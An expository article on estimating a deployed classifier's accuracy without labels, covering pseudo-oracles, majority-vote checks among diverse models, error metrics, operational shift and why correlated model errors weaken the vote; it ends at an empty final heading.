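# Checking a classifier by majority vote of diverse models, and why the check weakens when training data are unrepresentative

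## Checking a classifier when the right answers are unknown

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a picture of handwriting. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of inputs that get the right label, on labelled examples they kept out of the training. After release, new inputs usually come without labels, so developers can't measure accuracy this way. One automatic check runs several differently built models on the same input and flags the classifier's answer when most of them disagree with it.

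A company might use a classifier to read handwritten digits on thousands of forms a day. The classifier scored 96% before release, but nobody has typed in the true digits from these forms, because the company bought it to avoid that work. If its accuracy is still 96%, it misreads four digits in every hundred. If a new scanner has lowered its accuracy to 85%, it misreads fifteen, but the output is still a column of digits and looks no different. The company cannot tell which has happened from the score before release, because that score describes the examples the developers had. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, cite earlier work by Recht and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of classifiers can drop significantly on completely new data.

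### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle for a program that squares numbers is easy to write, because it only has to check that the output equals the input times itself. For most software in industry, according to the survey, testers have no such formal statement of what the program should do, so a person has to inspect and judge each output. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining whether a program's output is correct, preferably without relying on a person.

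With some programs, the person cannot judge the output either. In 1981, Davis and Weyuker described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Weyuker wrote about the subject again a year later, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Davis and Weyuker proposed using a pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently for the same task, perhaps in another programming language. The tester gives both programs the same input and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong. If they match, the tester accepts the output, although both programs may have made the same mistake.

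Engineers of fault-tolerant computers had a similar idea, N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run in parallel and a vote decides which output to use. Barr and colleagues combine the two ideas in one rule, which runs *k* independent versions, counts how often the most common output occurs, and accepts that output if the count reaches a threshold *t*. When *t* equals *k*, every version has to agree, which extends the two-program comparison to any number of programs. With a lower threshold, the rule becomes a vote.

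Murphy, Kaiser and Arias applied the pseudo-oracle to machine learning software in *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*. They were testing MartiRank, an algorithm that ranks devices by how likely they are to fail, and had two implementations, an original in Perl and a faster version in C. The two produced different rankings on data with missing values. The difference showed that there was a fault but not where it was, so the testers had to trace the order of the examples through each round of sorting. The fault was in the Perl version, whose sorting code relied on comparisons staying consistent with one another even when one of the values was missing.

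In the same paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that testers of the machine-learning applications they considered have no reliable oracle to give the right output for an arbitrary input. Later work on classifiers often repeats this remark. Murphy and colleagues were concerned with bugs in code, and said that their tests did not check whether an algorithm learns well. But the remark applies at least as strongly to accuracy, since a digit reader can implement its learning algorithm without bugs and still mistake a 7 for a 1.

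Two correct implementations of the same deterministic algorithm must give the same output, so if one serves as a pseudo-oracle for the other, any difference exposes a bug. Two trained classifiers can differ without a bug in either. Liem and Panichella (2020) point out in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that two models with the same accuracy need not be right on the same inputs. If they label a picture differently, at least one label is wrong (assuming the picture has only one right label), but the mistake may just as well be in the checking model's label.

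Metamorphic testing is another check, and it needs no second program. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, or change it predictably, and looks for violations. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), by Murphy, Kaiser, Hu and Wu, applied the method to machine learning. If a program computes *e* to the power of *x*, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. A digit classifier should give the same answer for a picture and a slightly brighter copy. A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but the test misses consistent errors, such as classifying both copies of a 7 as a 1.

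### Two ways to estimate accuracy in use

The oracle problem is easy to overlook during development. Supervised learning needs inputs that somebody has already labelled, so Liem and Panichella argue that one could say no oracle problem exists while developers train and evaluate the model. The problem returns when the model receives an input from outside the dataset, because there is no label to check its output against.

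Guerriero and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating a deployed classifier's accuracy. The first is an automatic pseudo-oracle, which passes or fails each of the classifier's answers. It is often built from machine-learning models, and a majority vote of other models is one example. The work is mostly in building and tuning it once, after which it runs without human help while the classifier is in use. However, automatic pseudo-oracles typically mark many correct answers as wrong. The second way is to have people label a sample of the inputs the classifier receives in use. This takes new work each time, but people don't tend to make the same mistakes as the models, and the resulting estimate is usually more accurate.

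Labelling a random sample takes considerable work. With 500 digits and a reader that is 96% accurate, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.7 percentage points, and roughly 480 of the labels go to digits the reader got right. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) therefore treats the task as choosing the smallest sample that still gives an unbiased estimate with high confidence. A sample provides an estimate of how often the reader errs, but it doesn't show which of the thousands of forms outside the sample were misread. A pseudo-oracle can be used to hold back a doubtful form before anyone acts on it.

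Human labels are a better standard, though not a perfect one. Liem and Panichella ran four image classifiers on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection that people had sorted into a thousand categories. For 2,269 pictures (4.5%), none of the four had the official label among its five best guesses, although each model's five best guesses included the label for more than 90% of the pictures overall. Some of those pictures are surely just hard. But some categories also overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook" or "palace" and "castle", so a model can contradict the label and still describe the picture correctly. Ten digits overlap much less than a thousand kinds of object, but some handwritten 4s could be 9s.

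### The four outcomes of a verdict

A pseudo-oracle checks the deployed model's answers one at a time. Each answer is right or wrong, and the pseudo-oracle either passes it or raises an alarm, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented to illustrate a case where the digit reader has read 10,000 digits and is still 96% accurate.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
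| Alarm | 480 (false alarms) | 300 (detected failures) | 780 |
| Pass | 9,120 (correct passes) | 100 (missed failures) | 9,220 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The literature often calls an alarm a "positive", so a false alarm is a false positive and a missed failure a false negative. Four measures follow from the table:

- The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of wrong answers that raise an alarm: 300 of 400, or 75%.
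- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of right answers that raise an alarm: 480 of 9,600, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that point at a wrong answer: 300 of 780, or about 38%.
- Predicted accuracy is the share of all answers that the pseudo-oracle passes: 9,220 of 10,000, or 92.2%. The actual accuracy is 96%.

More than three alarms in five are false here, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. There are 24 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the small share of right answers that trigger alarms outnumbers the large share of wrong answers that do. Precision therefore depends on the deployed model's accuracy as well as on the pseudo-oracle. If that accuracy fell to 70% and the pseudo-oracle's two rates stayed the same, it would raise 2,250 justified alarms and 350 false ones, for a precision of 87%.

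Testing theory defines the same ideas more strictly. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and so misses no failures, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and so raises no false alarms. They note that test oracles cannot in general be both. For a pseudo-oracle made of fallible classifiers, the practical question is how often it misses failures and how often it raises false alarms.

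Predicted accuracy mixes the two shortfalls. If *a* stands for the actual accuracy,

predicted accuracy = *a* × (1 − FPR) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − TPR).

The first term counts the right answers that pass the check, and the second counts the wrong answers that pass. The predicted accuracy minus the actual accuracy is therefore the number of missed failures minus the number of false alarms, divided by the total number of answers. In the table, this is (100 − 480) / 10,000, or −3.8 percentage points. At an actual accuracy of 70%, the same false-alarm and missed-failure rates would give a predicted accuracy of 74%, so the pseudo-oracle that underestimates a good classifier's accuracy would overestimate a bad one's.

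The predicted and actual accuracy can also match closely when the check is useless. Suppose a pseudo-oracle raised 400 alarms on the 10,000 digits, all on right answers, and missed all 400 of the classifier's mistakes. Its predicted accuracy would be 96%, exactly correct, but its detection rate would be zero. An operator who wants only the overall accuracy might accept that for a while, but one who wants to catch misread forms needs the detection rate and the precision.

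In an experiment by Guerriero and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one pseudo-oracle overestimated the deployed network's accuracy and another underestimated it. The network's actual accuracy in the first round was 0.859. SelfChecker, which examines the internal features of the network under test, predicted 0.881. DNN-OS, which adds rules about where the digits come from, predicted 0.833. On average, SelfChecker's missed failures therefore outnumbered its false alarms by about 22 per thousand digits, while DNN-OS's false alarms outnumbered its missed failures by about 26 per thousand. These differences don't show how many errors of each kind there were.

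If the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are known and stay constant, an operator can turn the formula around and recover the actual accuracy:

*a* = (predicted accuracy − 1 + TPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the figures from the table, (0.922 − 1 + 0.75) / (0.75 − 0.05) gives 0.96, as it should. The weak point is the assumption that the rates stay constant. Somebody has to measure them on labelled data, usually before release, and they remain accurate afterwards only to the extent that the inputs in use resemble those data.

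### Three kinds of operational shift

Operational shift is any difference between the training data and the inputs or labels that occur when the system is in use. Statisticians usually categorize it by which probability distribution has changed. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, P(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(*y*) is how often each label is correct, and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely each label is for a given input.

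In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, the company replaces its scanner, and the new pictures have thinner, paler strokes. Each picture still shows the same digit it would have shown with the old scanner, but the classifier now receives pictures of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data.

Label shift, in its standard sense, is a change in P(*y*), the class frequencies, while the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, the forms might start to require prices in round hundreds, which would make zeros far more common, though people would write them as before. The reader's overall accuracy can then change even if its accuracy on each digit does not, because zeros make up more of the total and it may read them better or worse than other digits. Label shift can also change the best guess for an ambiguous picture. A scrawl that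 could be a 0 or a 6 is more likely to be a 0 when most digits are zeros.

Concept shift changes the relationship between input and label, P(*y* | *x*). Suppose the company begins to process forms from a country where people write the 1 with a long upstroke. A picture that used to mean 7 now means 1. Because the picture looks the same, the classifier will keep answering 7 as confidently as before.

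The names are less settled in work on pseudo-oracles. Guerriero and colleagues introduce "label shift" as a change in the distribution of labels, which is close to the standard sense, but then describe concept shift, where inputs resemble the training examples but belong to a different class from the one the network learned. Their experiment follows the second description. From the fourth round on, they swap the labels 2 and 7 in the operational data and leave the images unchanged. Because 2s and 7s are about equally common in MNIST, the swap hardly alters the class frequencies, and a method that corrects for label shift in the standard sense would have almost nothing to correct. The network's actual accuracy nevertheless fell to 0.700 in the fourth round, while SelfChecker predicted 0.868.

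*Assessing Operational Accuracy of CNN-based Image Classifiers using an Oracle Surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term, listing label shift among the unexpected phenomena that knowledge about the input data can help a pseudo-oracle withstand. For any such claim, it is worth checking whether the experimenters changed the pictures, the proportions of the classes, or the labels that belong to the pictures.

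## Turning several models' votes into a pass or fail verdict

A majority oracle is a pseudo-oracle that takes the most-voted label of several models as the right one. Some papers call it a cross-referencing oracle. Besides the deployed model, it needs one or more comparison models, which label the same inputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the comparison models, or obtain trained ones, for the same task and the same list of labels as the deployed model.
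2. Run each new input through the deployed model and all the comparison models, and record the label from each.
3. Count the votes for each label.
4. Take the label with the most votes as the winner, provided it reaches a threshold chosen beforehand, such as half of the votes.
5. Compare the deployed model's label with the winner. If they match, record a pass. If they differ, raise an alarm.
6. If no label wins, apply a rule chosen beforehand: pass, alarm or no verdict.

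Suppose the digit reader labels a handwritten digit 7, and two comparison models both label it 1. The label 1 wins two to one, so the check raises an alarm. If one of the comparison models had also answered 7, the digit reader's answer would have passed, regardless of which digit the writer meant.

### Programs that should give the same answer

In *Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software* (2016; a 2018 version lists Srisakaokul first), Alebiosu, Srisakaokul and colleagues used this kind of vote to find bugs. They collected different people's implementations of the same learning algorithm and gave them all the same training data and inputs. The MartiRank test had only two implementations, so either could have been at fault, but with ten or twenty, the program in the minority is the natural one to suspect.

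The team tested 20 programs for *k*-nearest neighbours (kNN), which gives an input the most common label among the *k* training examples most like it. Another ten programs implemented Naive Bayes, which uses how often each feature occurs in each class to pick the most probable class. The programs ranged from student projects to established packages such as Weka. Correct programs can produce different outputs if their settings differ, so the team set *k* to 1 in every kNN program and grouped programs by built-in settings, such as how they rescaled the data.

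The program under test had a vote like all the others. A label won if at least half of the programs produced it. With an even number of programs, two labels can each reach half. The team treated such a tie as uncertain and did not count it against any program. In their illustration with six programs, the first input splits the vote three to three, so no program fails. On the other five inputs, one program is in the minority three times and another once.

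Of the 30 programs, 14 disagreed with the majority at least once. Alebiosu and colleagues investigated these disagreements and found nine previously unknown faults, five in Naive Bayes programs and four in kNN programs. One kNN program failed eight tests, but the team found no fault in it.

The majority label here stands for the label that a correct implementation of the algorithm would produce. That label may not be the true one, as when the bug-free digit reader mistakes a 7 for a 1. A check for bugs should pass such an answer, but a check of a deployed classifier's accuracy should flag it.

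### Networks that can each be wrong

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) looked for wrong predictions using three neural networks of different designs for each of five datasets. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the networks were LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Each of these was 98% to 99% accurate, so they seldom disagreed on ordinary test pictures. DeepXplore therefore creates pictures on which they disagree.

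It starts from an unlabelled picture *x* to which all the networks give the same label *c*. It then selects one network *j* at random and changes the picture in small steps that increase

Σ F*ₖ*(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ F*ⱼ*(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ f*ₙ*(*x*),

where the sum covers every network *k* except *j*, and F*ₖ*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to label *c*. The first term keeps the other networks on the original label, and the second drives network *j* away from it. The third raises the output of a neuron that no earlier test had activated, so that the tests exercise more of each network. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The search for that picture ends when network *j* gives a different label from the rest. The user can restrict the changes, for example to making the whole picture lighter or darker, so that it still shows the same thing.

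Pei and colleagues started with 2,000 digits for each MNIST network and obtained between 827 and 1,968 pictures on which that network disagreed with the others. These counts are a poor measure of how often the networks disagree in ordinary use, because the method searches for disagreement. In a driving example, a network steered left for one picture of a road but right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

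Pei and colleagues also used the majority vote to label the new pictures for retraining, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. Adding 100 of these pictures to the MNIST training data improved average accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of randomly selected or adversarial pictures. But the search keeps the other two networks on the label that all three gave the original picture, so the majority label is normally that label again. If all three networks mislabeled the original, the vote would normally add the same wrong label to the training data.

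In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet-5, one on the normal MNIST data and one on a version with 30% of the 9s labelled 1. DeepXplore generated pictures that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. The researchers then searched for the training pictures most similar to these, and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. The comparison could expose the bad labels because one network had been trained without them.

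Separate networks take far longer to train than to run. Pei and colleagues put the training of VGG-16, a large image classifier, at up to seven days on one graphics processor, against about 120 milliseconds per picture for a prediction and the calculation that guides the search. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compares a network with parts of itself. A network processes a picture in successive layers, and DISSECTOR trains sub-models on top of the network under test to follow how its prediction develops. Confidence should rise from layer to layer on an input the network can handle, while the guesses along the way are likely to be confused on an unfamiliar one.

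DISSECTOR separated unfamiliar inputs from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.8935. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The check added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time. Unlike the procedure above, DISSECTOR doesn't count votes, and its user has to decide how suspicious an input must be before it raises an alarm.

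Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, groups multiple-implementation testing, DeepXplore and DISSECTOR together. In his view, all three judge an answer by what several models have learned from the training set, so any bias in that set can affect their judgments.

### Three models

Guerriero's own majority oracle consists of three networks, including the one under assessment. Let *d* be the deployed model's label, and *a* and *b* the labels from the two comparison models. There are three possibilities:

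- At least one of *a* and *b* equals *d*. The deployed model's label then has two or three votes, and it passes.
- *a* and *b* are equal to each other but differ from *d*. The deployed model loses by two votes to one, and there is an alarm.
- All three labels differ. This is full disagreement, and there is no majority.

If the check passes when all three models give different answers, it raises an alarm only when the two comparison models agree with each other and disagree with the deployed model.

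The detection rate and the false-alarm rate follow from this rule under some simple assumptions. There are *n* classes, and each comparison model is right with probability *p*. When a model is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the *n* − 1 wrong labels, so each of them has probability *q* = (1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1). The models' errors are independent, which means that knowing one model is wrong on an input doesn't change the probability that another is wrong on it too. Then

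detection rate = *p*² + (*n* − 2)*q*²

false-alarm rate = (*n* − 1)*q*².

The first formula applies when the deployed model is wrong. The two comparison models outvote it if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both give the same wrong label and that label differs from the deployed model's. There are *n* − 2 such labels, and both models choose a particular one with probability *q*². The second formula applies when the deployed model is right, so the comparison models can outvote it only by agreeing on one of the *n* − 1 wrong labels.

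With ten classes and models that are 90% accurate, *q* is 0.1 / 9, or about 0.011. The detection rate is 0.81 + 0.001, or about 0.81, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.001. Nearly all detections come from inputs that both comparison models get right. False alarms are rare because the two models err independently and must both give the same one of nine wrong labels. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the false-alarm rate would be 0.01, nine times as high.

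### When no label wins

In the thesis, Guerriero counts full disagreement as a pass. In the 2023 journal article on their oracle surrogate, Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues write only that the majority oracle makes no decision in this case, so it is unclear how such answers count toward the predicted accuracy. To show how much the choice matters, the table applies three possible rules to 10,000 inputs under the assumptions above, with a deployed model that is also 90% accurate and so makes 1,000 errors.

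| Rule for full disagreement | Detected failures | Missed failures | False alarms | No verdict | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 811 | 189 | 10 | 0 | 91.8% |
| Alarm | 978 | 22 | 90 | 0 | 89.3% |
| No verdict | 811 | 22 | 10 | 247 | 91.6% |

The last row shows predicted accuracy computed from the 9,753 inputs that received a verdict. Of the 189 failures that the first rule missed, 167 are cases of full disagreement. In the other 22, a comparison model repeats the deployed model's mistake.

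The three models disagree fully, each giving a different label, on 247 inputs, and the deployed model is right on only 80 of them. A low rate is expected in general, because at most one of three different labels can be right. If the models are equally good on such inputs, the deployed model is right at most a third of the time. Passing these answers therefore means accepting a group that is mostly wrong, but nearly every remaining alarm is justified (811 of 821, compared with 978 of 1,068 if full disagreement raises an alarm).

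Alebiosu and colleagues could ignore undecided tests with little harm, since a bug missed on one input may show up on another. For a deployed classifier, however, each wrong answer is a separate failure, so catching one misread form does not make up for missing another.

For systems where mistakes are dangerous, several researchers treat disagreement among models as a separate output. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, paired networks on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and called a digit "undecided" when the two labels differed. A simple fully connected network was right on 98.40% of the digits by itself. When it was paired with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, both networks were right on 98.23% of the digits, agreed on a wrong label for 0.19%, and differed on 1.58%.

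If every disagreement between the two models counted as an alarm on the simpler network, the check would have caught errors on 1.41% of all digits, missed errors on another 0.19%, and raised false alarms on 0.17%. So even one comparison model can make a useful check, though it cannot show which model is right when the two differ.

Undecided inputs still have to be handled somehow. *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, describes a system that passes them to an outside decision maker, which might make a car slow down. Instead of taking a vote, the system uses additional networks to estimate whether each classifier in a sequence is likely to be right, and it refers an input if none of the classifiers seems fit to handle it. On 12,630 pictures of German road signs, the first classifier alone was wrong on 37.5%. The full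 system labelled 64.1% correctly and 7.9% wrongly, and referred the remaining 28.0%.

### Who votes, and how much a vote counts

The deployed model can be one of the voters or only the subject of the vote. With two comparison models, the verdict is the same either way if undecided cases pass, because an alarm requires the comparison models to agree with each other.

With three comparison models, giving the deployed model a vote does make a difference. Under the same assumptions as before, two of the three can raise an alarm when the deployed model has no vote. The detection rate is then about 97.5% and the false-alarm rate 0.33%. If the deployed model also votes, some of these alarms become two-to-two ties. Counting ties as passes lowers the detection rate to 94.8% and the false-alarm rate to 0.03%.

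A simple vote also counts every model equally, regardless of accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the deployed model is 99% accurate, and two independent comparison models are each 70% accurate. If both comparison models disagree with the deployed model, the odds that the deployed model is right are 0.99 × 0.3² to 0.01 × 0.7², or about 18 to 1. A simple majority vote would still raise an alarm. A weighted vote avoids this by giving more accurate models more influence, but it requires estimating each model's accuracy on labelled data first.

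Another kind of weighting uses the score a network gives to each label. Doran and Reif tried this with two convolutional networks that were right on 99.58% and 99.51% of the digits. Comparing only the labels, they found that both networks were right on 99.33%, both gave the same wrong label on 0.21%, and the two differed on 0.46%. When they added the scores and took the label with the highest total, the pair was right on 99.63%, slightly better than either network alone. But adding scores always produces a winner, so the other 0.37% were wrong answers, none of them marked "undecided". In a majority oracle, adding scores can settle cases where every network chooses a different label, but one very confident and mistaken network can outweigh the others.

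The effect of the threshold depends on the rule for undecided cases. If these cases pass, a higher threshold produces fewer alarms, because fewer majorities are large enough to overrule the deployed model. If they count as alarms, or if the system withholds an answer for them, a higher threshold makes the check stricter.

In *Herds of Dumb Models*, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández tested an extreme version of the strict approach, using 128 small networks with randomly chosen designs, divided into eight groups of 16. Each group answered "I don't know" when its members did not agree strongly enough. On 300 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the groups each labelled 172 to 180 correctly and one to eight wrongly. All eight groups agreed on the right label for 134 pictures, and they never all agreed on a wrong one.

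Zero errors in 134 pictures is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%. The rule also left the other 166 of the 300 pictures without an agreed label, and Mc Guire and colleagues acknowledge that their method rejects too many inputs for practical use.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Mc Guire and colleagues base their method on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Its standard form assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is right, and that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is greater than one half, a majority of several voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If *p* is less than one half, that probability falls towards 0, and if *p* is exactly one half, it stays at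 one half.

If three voters are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With *p* = 0.9, the majority of three is right with probability 0.972, and the majority of five with probability 0.991. More voters are needed when each is less accurate. With *p* = 0.6, three voters reach only 0.648, while 101 reach about 0.98.

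The correct label wins the vote more easily when a classifier has ten labels than when it has two. It always wins if more than half of the models choose it, and it can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several labels.

The theorem would explain why a panel of imperfect models can be more accurate than any of its members. Alebiosu and colleagues ran a small test of this with only the faulty programs voting. Among the kNN programs, the majority label was still correct for 29 of 30 flowers, the same as with the full panel, because the programs tended to fail on different flowers. Among the Naive Bayes programs, the number fell from 28 to 23. Only four of those programs were faulty, and three of the four gave incorrect predictions.

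They concluded that the vote becomes more effective as the number of implementations grows, even if all of them are faulty. This follows from the theorem only if the additional programs fail independently and are right more than half the time. If twenty programs copied the same faulty routine, their vote would be no more reliable than a single program's.

The detection rate of 0.81 calculated above also assumes that the models err independently, which is unlikely when they are trained on the same data. Suppose all three models give the same wrong label on 5% of inputs and err independently on the rest, and each model is 90% accurate overall. The other two models then share half of the deployed model's mistakes, so the vote cannot detect those, and the detection rate drops to about 0.45. Guerriero measured rates between 0.29 and 0.50 for his three-network oracles. Testing each model separately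 would not reveal the problem, since every model would score 90% whether or not its errors were shared.

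## Choosing models that make different mistakes

A majority oracle needs models that make different mistakes, and their accuracy doesn't show whether they do. Software engineers faced the same uncertainty in the 1980s, when some began to doubt that separately written programs fail independently.

### Separately written programs

N-version programming dates from 1978 and relies on separate programmers making different mistakes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the main obstacle was cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Large language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with N-version programming again.

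Spare parts can make a machine far more reliable because physical parts wear out independently. Redundancy doesn't automatically help software in the same way, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, because software failures come from faults in the design, and two programmers can make the same design mistake.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separate versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*.

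Suppose each version failed on one test in 2,000 (an invented figure). If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one test in four million. There are 351 pairs, so two or more versions would fail together on only about 90 of a million tests. The real versions were extremely reliable individually, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports substantially more joint failures than independence would predict. The original experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

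Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem they had used. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they told critics who supported N-version programming that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. Voting could still help despite their result, because two versions can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet much less often than either version fails alone.

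Independence is easier to refute than to confirm. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independence implies one joint failure in 100 million inputs, so a million tests will probably show none whether or not the assumption is true. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for programs that must be extremely reliable. Classifiers fail often enough to make the test practical. Two independent models with 90% accuracy should both be wrong on about 100 of 10,000 labelled inputs, and a count of 300 would be clear evidence against independence.

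### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) developed a model that can explain why separately written programs fail together. The model's key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that a program's inputs vary in difficulty.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*, where the choice is among all the versions that programmers might write. If two programmers work without any contact, their versions both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs,

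P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If versions failed independently over all inputs, the probability that two fail together would be only the first term, (mean of θ)². The variance is zero when all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who never influence one another will write versions that fail together more often than independence predicts.

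For a digit reader, suppose that 90% of the digits are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy digits | Hard digits | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all digits | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One model is wrong | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Two models are both wrong | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |

Each model is 90% accurate, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of the digits. Instead, both are wrong on 3.25%. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 32.5% of the time, rather than 10%.

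When the same digits are hard for all three models, the majority oracle's detection rate falls to about 52%, from about 81% with two independent comparison models of the same accuracy. In the table, 55% of the deployed model's mistakes are on hard digits, where both comparison models are right with probability 0.45², or about 20%. The other 45% are on easy digits, where both are right with probability 0.95², or about 90%. Weighting these probabilities by the share of mistakes gives the 52%, which leaves out the few alarms raised when both comparison models agree on another wrong label.

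Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose all the models that misclassify a digit give it the same wrong label. A majority of three is then wrong on 6.4% of the digits, compared with 10% for one model, and a majority of five is wrong on 6.0%. But a majority of 101 is wrong on about 8.4%, because each model is more likely to be wrong than right on the hard digits, so a majority of many models is almost certain to be wrong on them. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

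In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, summarize the argument. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, then

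P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × θ_B = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that 80% of the digits are easy for both methods, 10% are hard only for A, and 10% are hard only for B, and that the failure rates on easy and hard digits are the same as before. Each method is still 90% accurate, but a model from A and a model from B are both wrong on only 0.75% of the digits. That is less than the 1% for independent models and less than a quarter of the 3.25% for two models from one method.

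Real methods rarely divide the hard inputs so neatly, since some scrawls are hard for any method to read. But a mixed pair always does at least as well as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because θ_A × θ_B never exceeds the average of θ_A² and θ_B². It may still do worse than two models from the better method. Rosales and colleagues cite Littlewood and Miller's view that common failures are less likely when the design decisions are logically unrelated, failures common to different decisions have different causes, and no method is better than the others.

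### Mistakes that a consensus cannot show

With trained models, the training sample and the random starting point take the place of the programmer. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) studies models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and proves a result about the label that most of them choose. The result measures mistakes against the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the label with the highest true probability for each input.

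The ideal label wins whenever more than half of the voters choose it, so the consensus can be wrong only on inputs that at least half of the voters get wrong. The consensus is therefore wrong on at most twice as many inputs as the average voter.

How close the consensus comes to that limit depends on how the mistakes overlap. Take three digit readers that each misread 100 of 1,000 digits:

- If no two readers misread the same digit, the majority is right on all 1,000.
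- If all three make the same mistakes on the same 100 digits, the majority is wrong on those 100.
- If exactly two readers make each mistake, the 300 individual mistakes form 150 pairs, and the majority is wrong on 150 digits.

In the last case the majority is only 85% accurate, although every reader is 90% accurate.

Nikolaou also shows what a model's rate of disagreement with the consensus measures. With two classes, let *β* be the share of inputs the model gets wrong, *δ* the share the consensus gets wrong, and *s* the share that both get wrong. Then

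disagreement = *β* + *δ* − 2*s*.

Suppose the consensus is wrong on 8% of inputs, and two models are each wrong on 10%. The first model makes the same mistake as the consensus on 6% of inputs, so it disagrees with the consensus on (10 − 6) + (8 − 6), or 6% of inputs. The second shares no mistakes with the consensus and disagrees with it on 18%. Judged by disagreement rate, the first model looks three times as good, though both are equally accurate. If the first model were deployed, a majority oracle would miss 60% of its mistakes, and a third of the alarms would be false.

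According to Nikolaou, one way a majority can share a mistake is if it includes many models of the same family, such as several versions of a linear model on a problem where the boundary between the classes is curved. The remedy is to group models that give nearly identical answers and give each group one vote. In Nikolaou's procedure, models that differ on at most about 5% of inputs form a group, and the one-vote rule applies only if one group contains at least a third of the models.

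The other is a one-sided error in the training labels. Suppose people labelled 30% of the 9s in the training data as 1 but labelled all the 1s correctly. Consider a scrawl that is a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3. Its training label would be 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51. Every model that has learned the training labels perfectly will call it a 1. Grouping doesn't help, because the mistake appears in every group. Test data with the same labelling error wouldn't reveal it either. Pei and colleagues could expose such labels only because one of their networks had trained without them.

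### Measuring overlap

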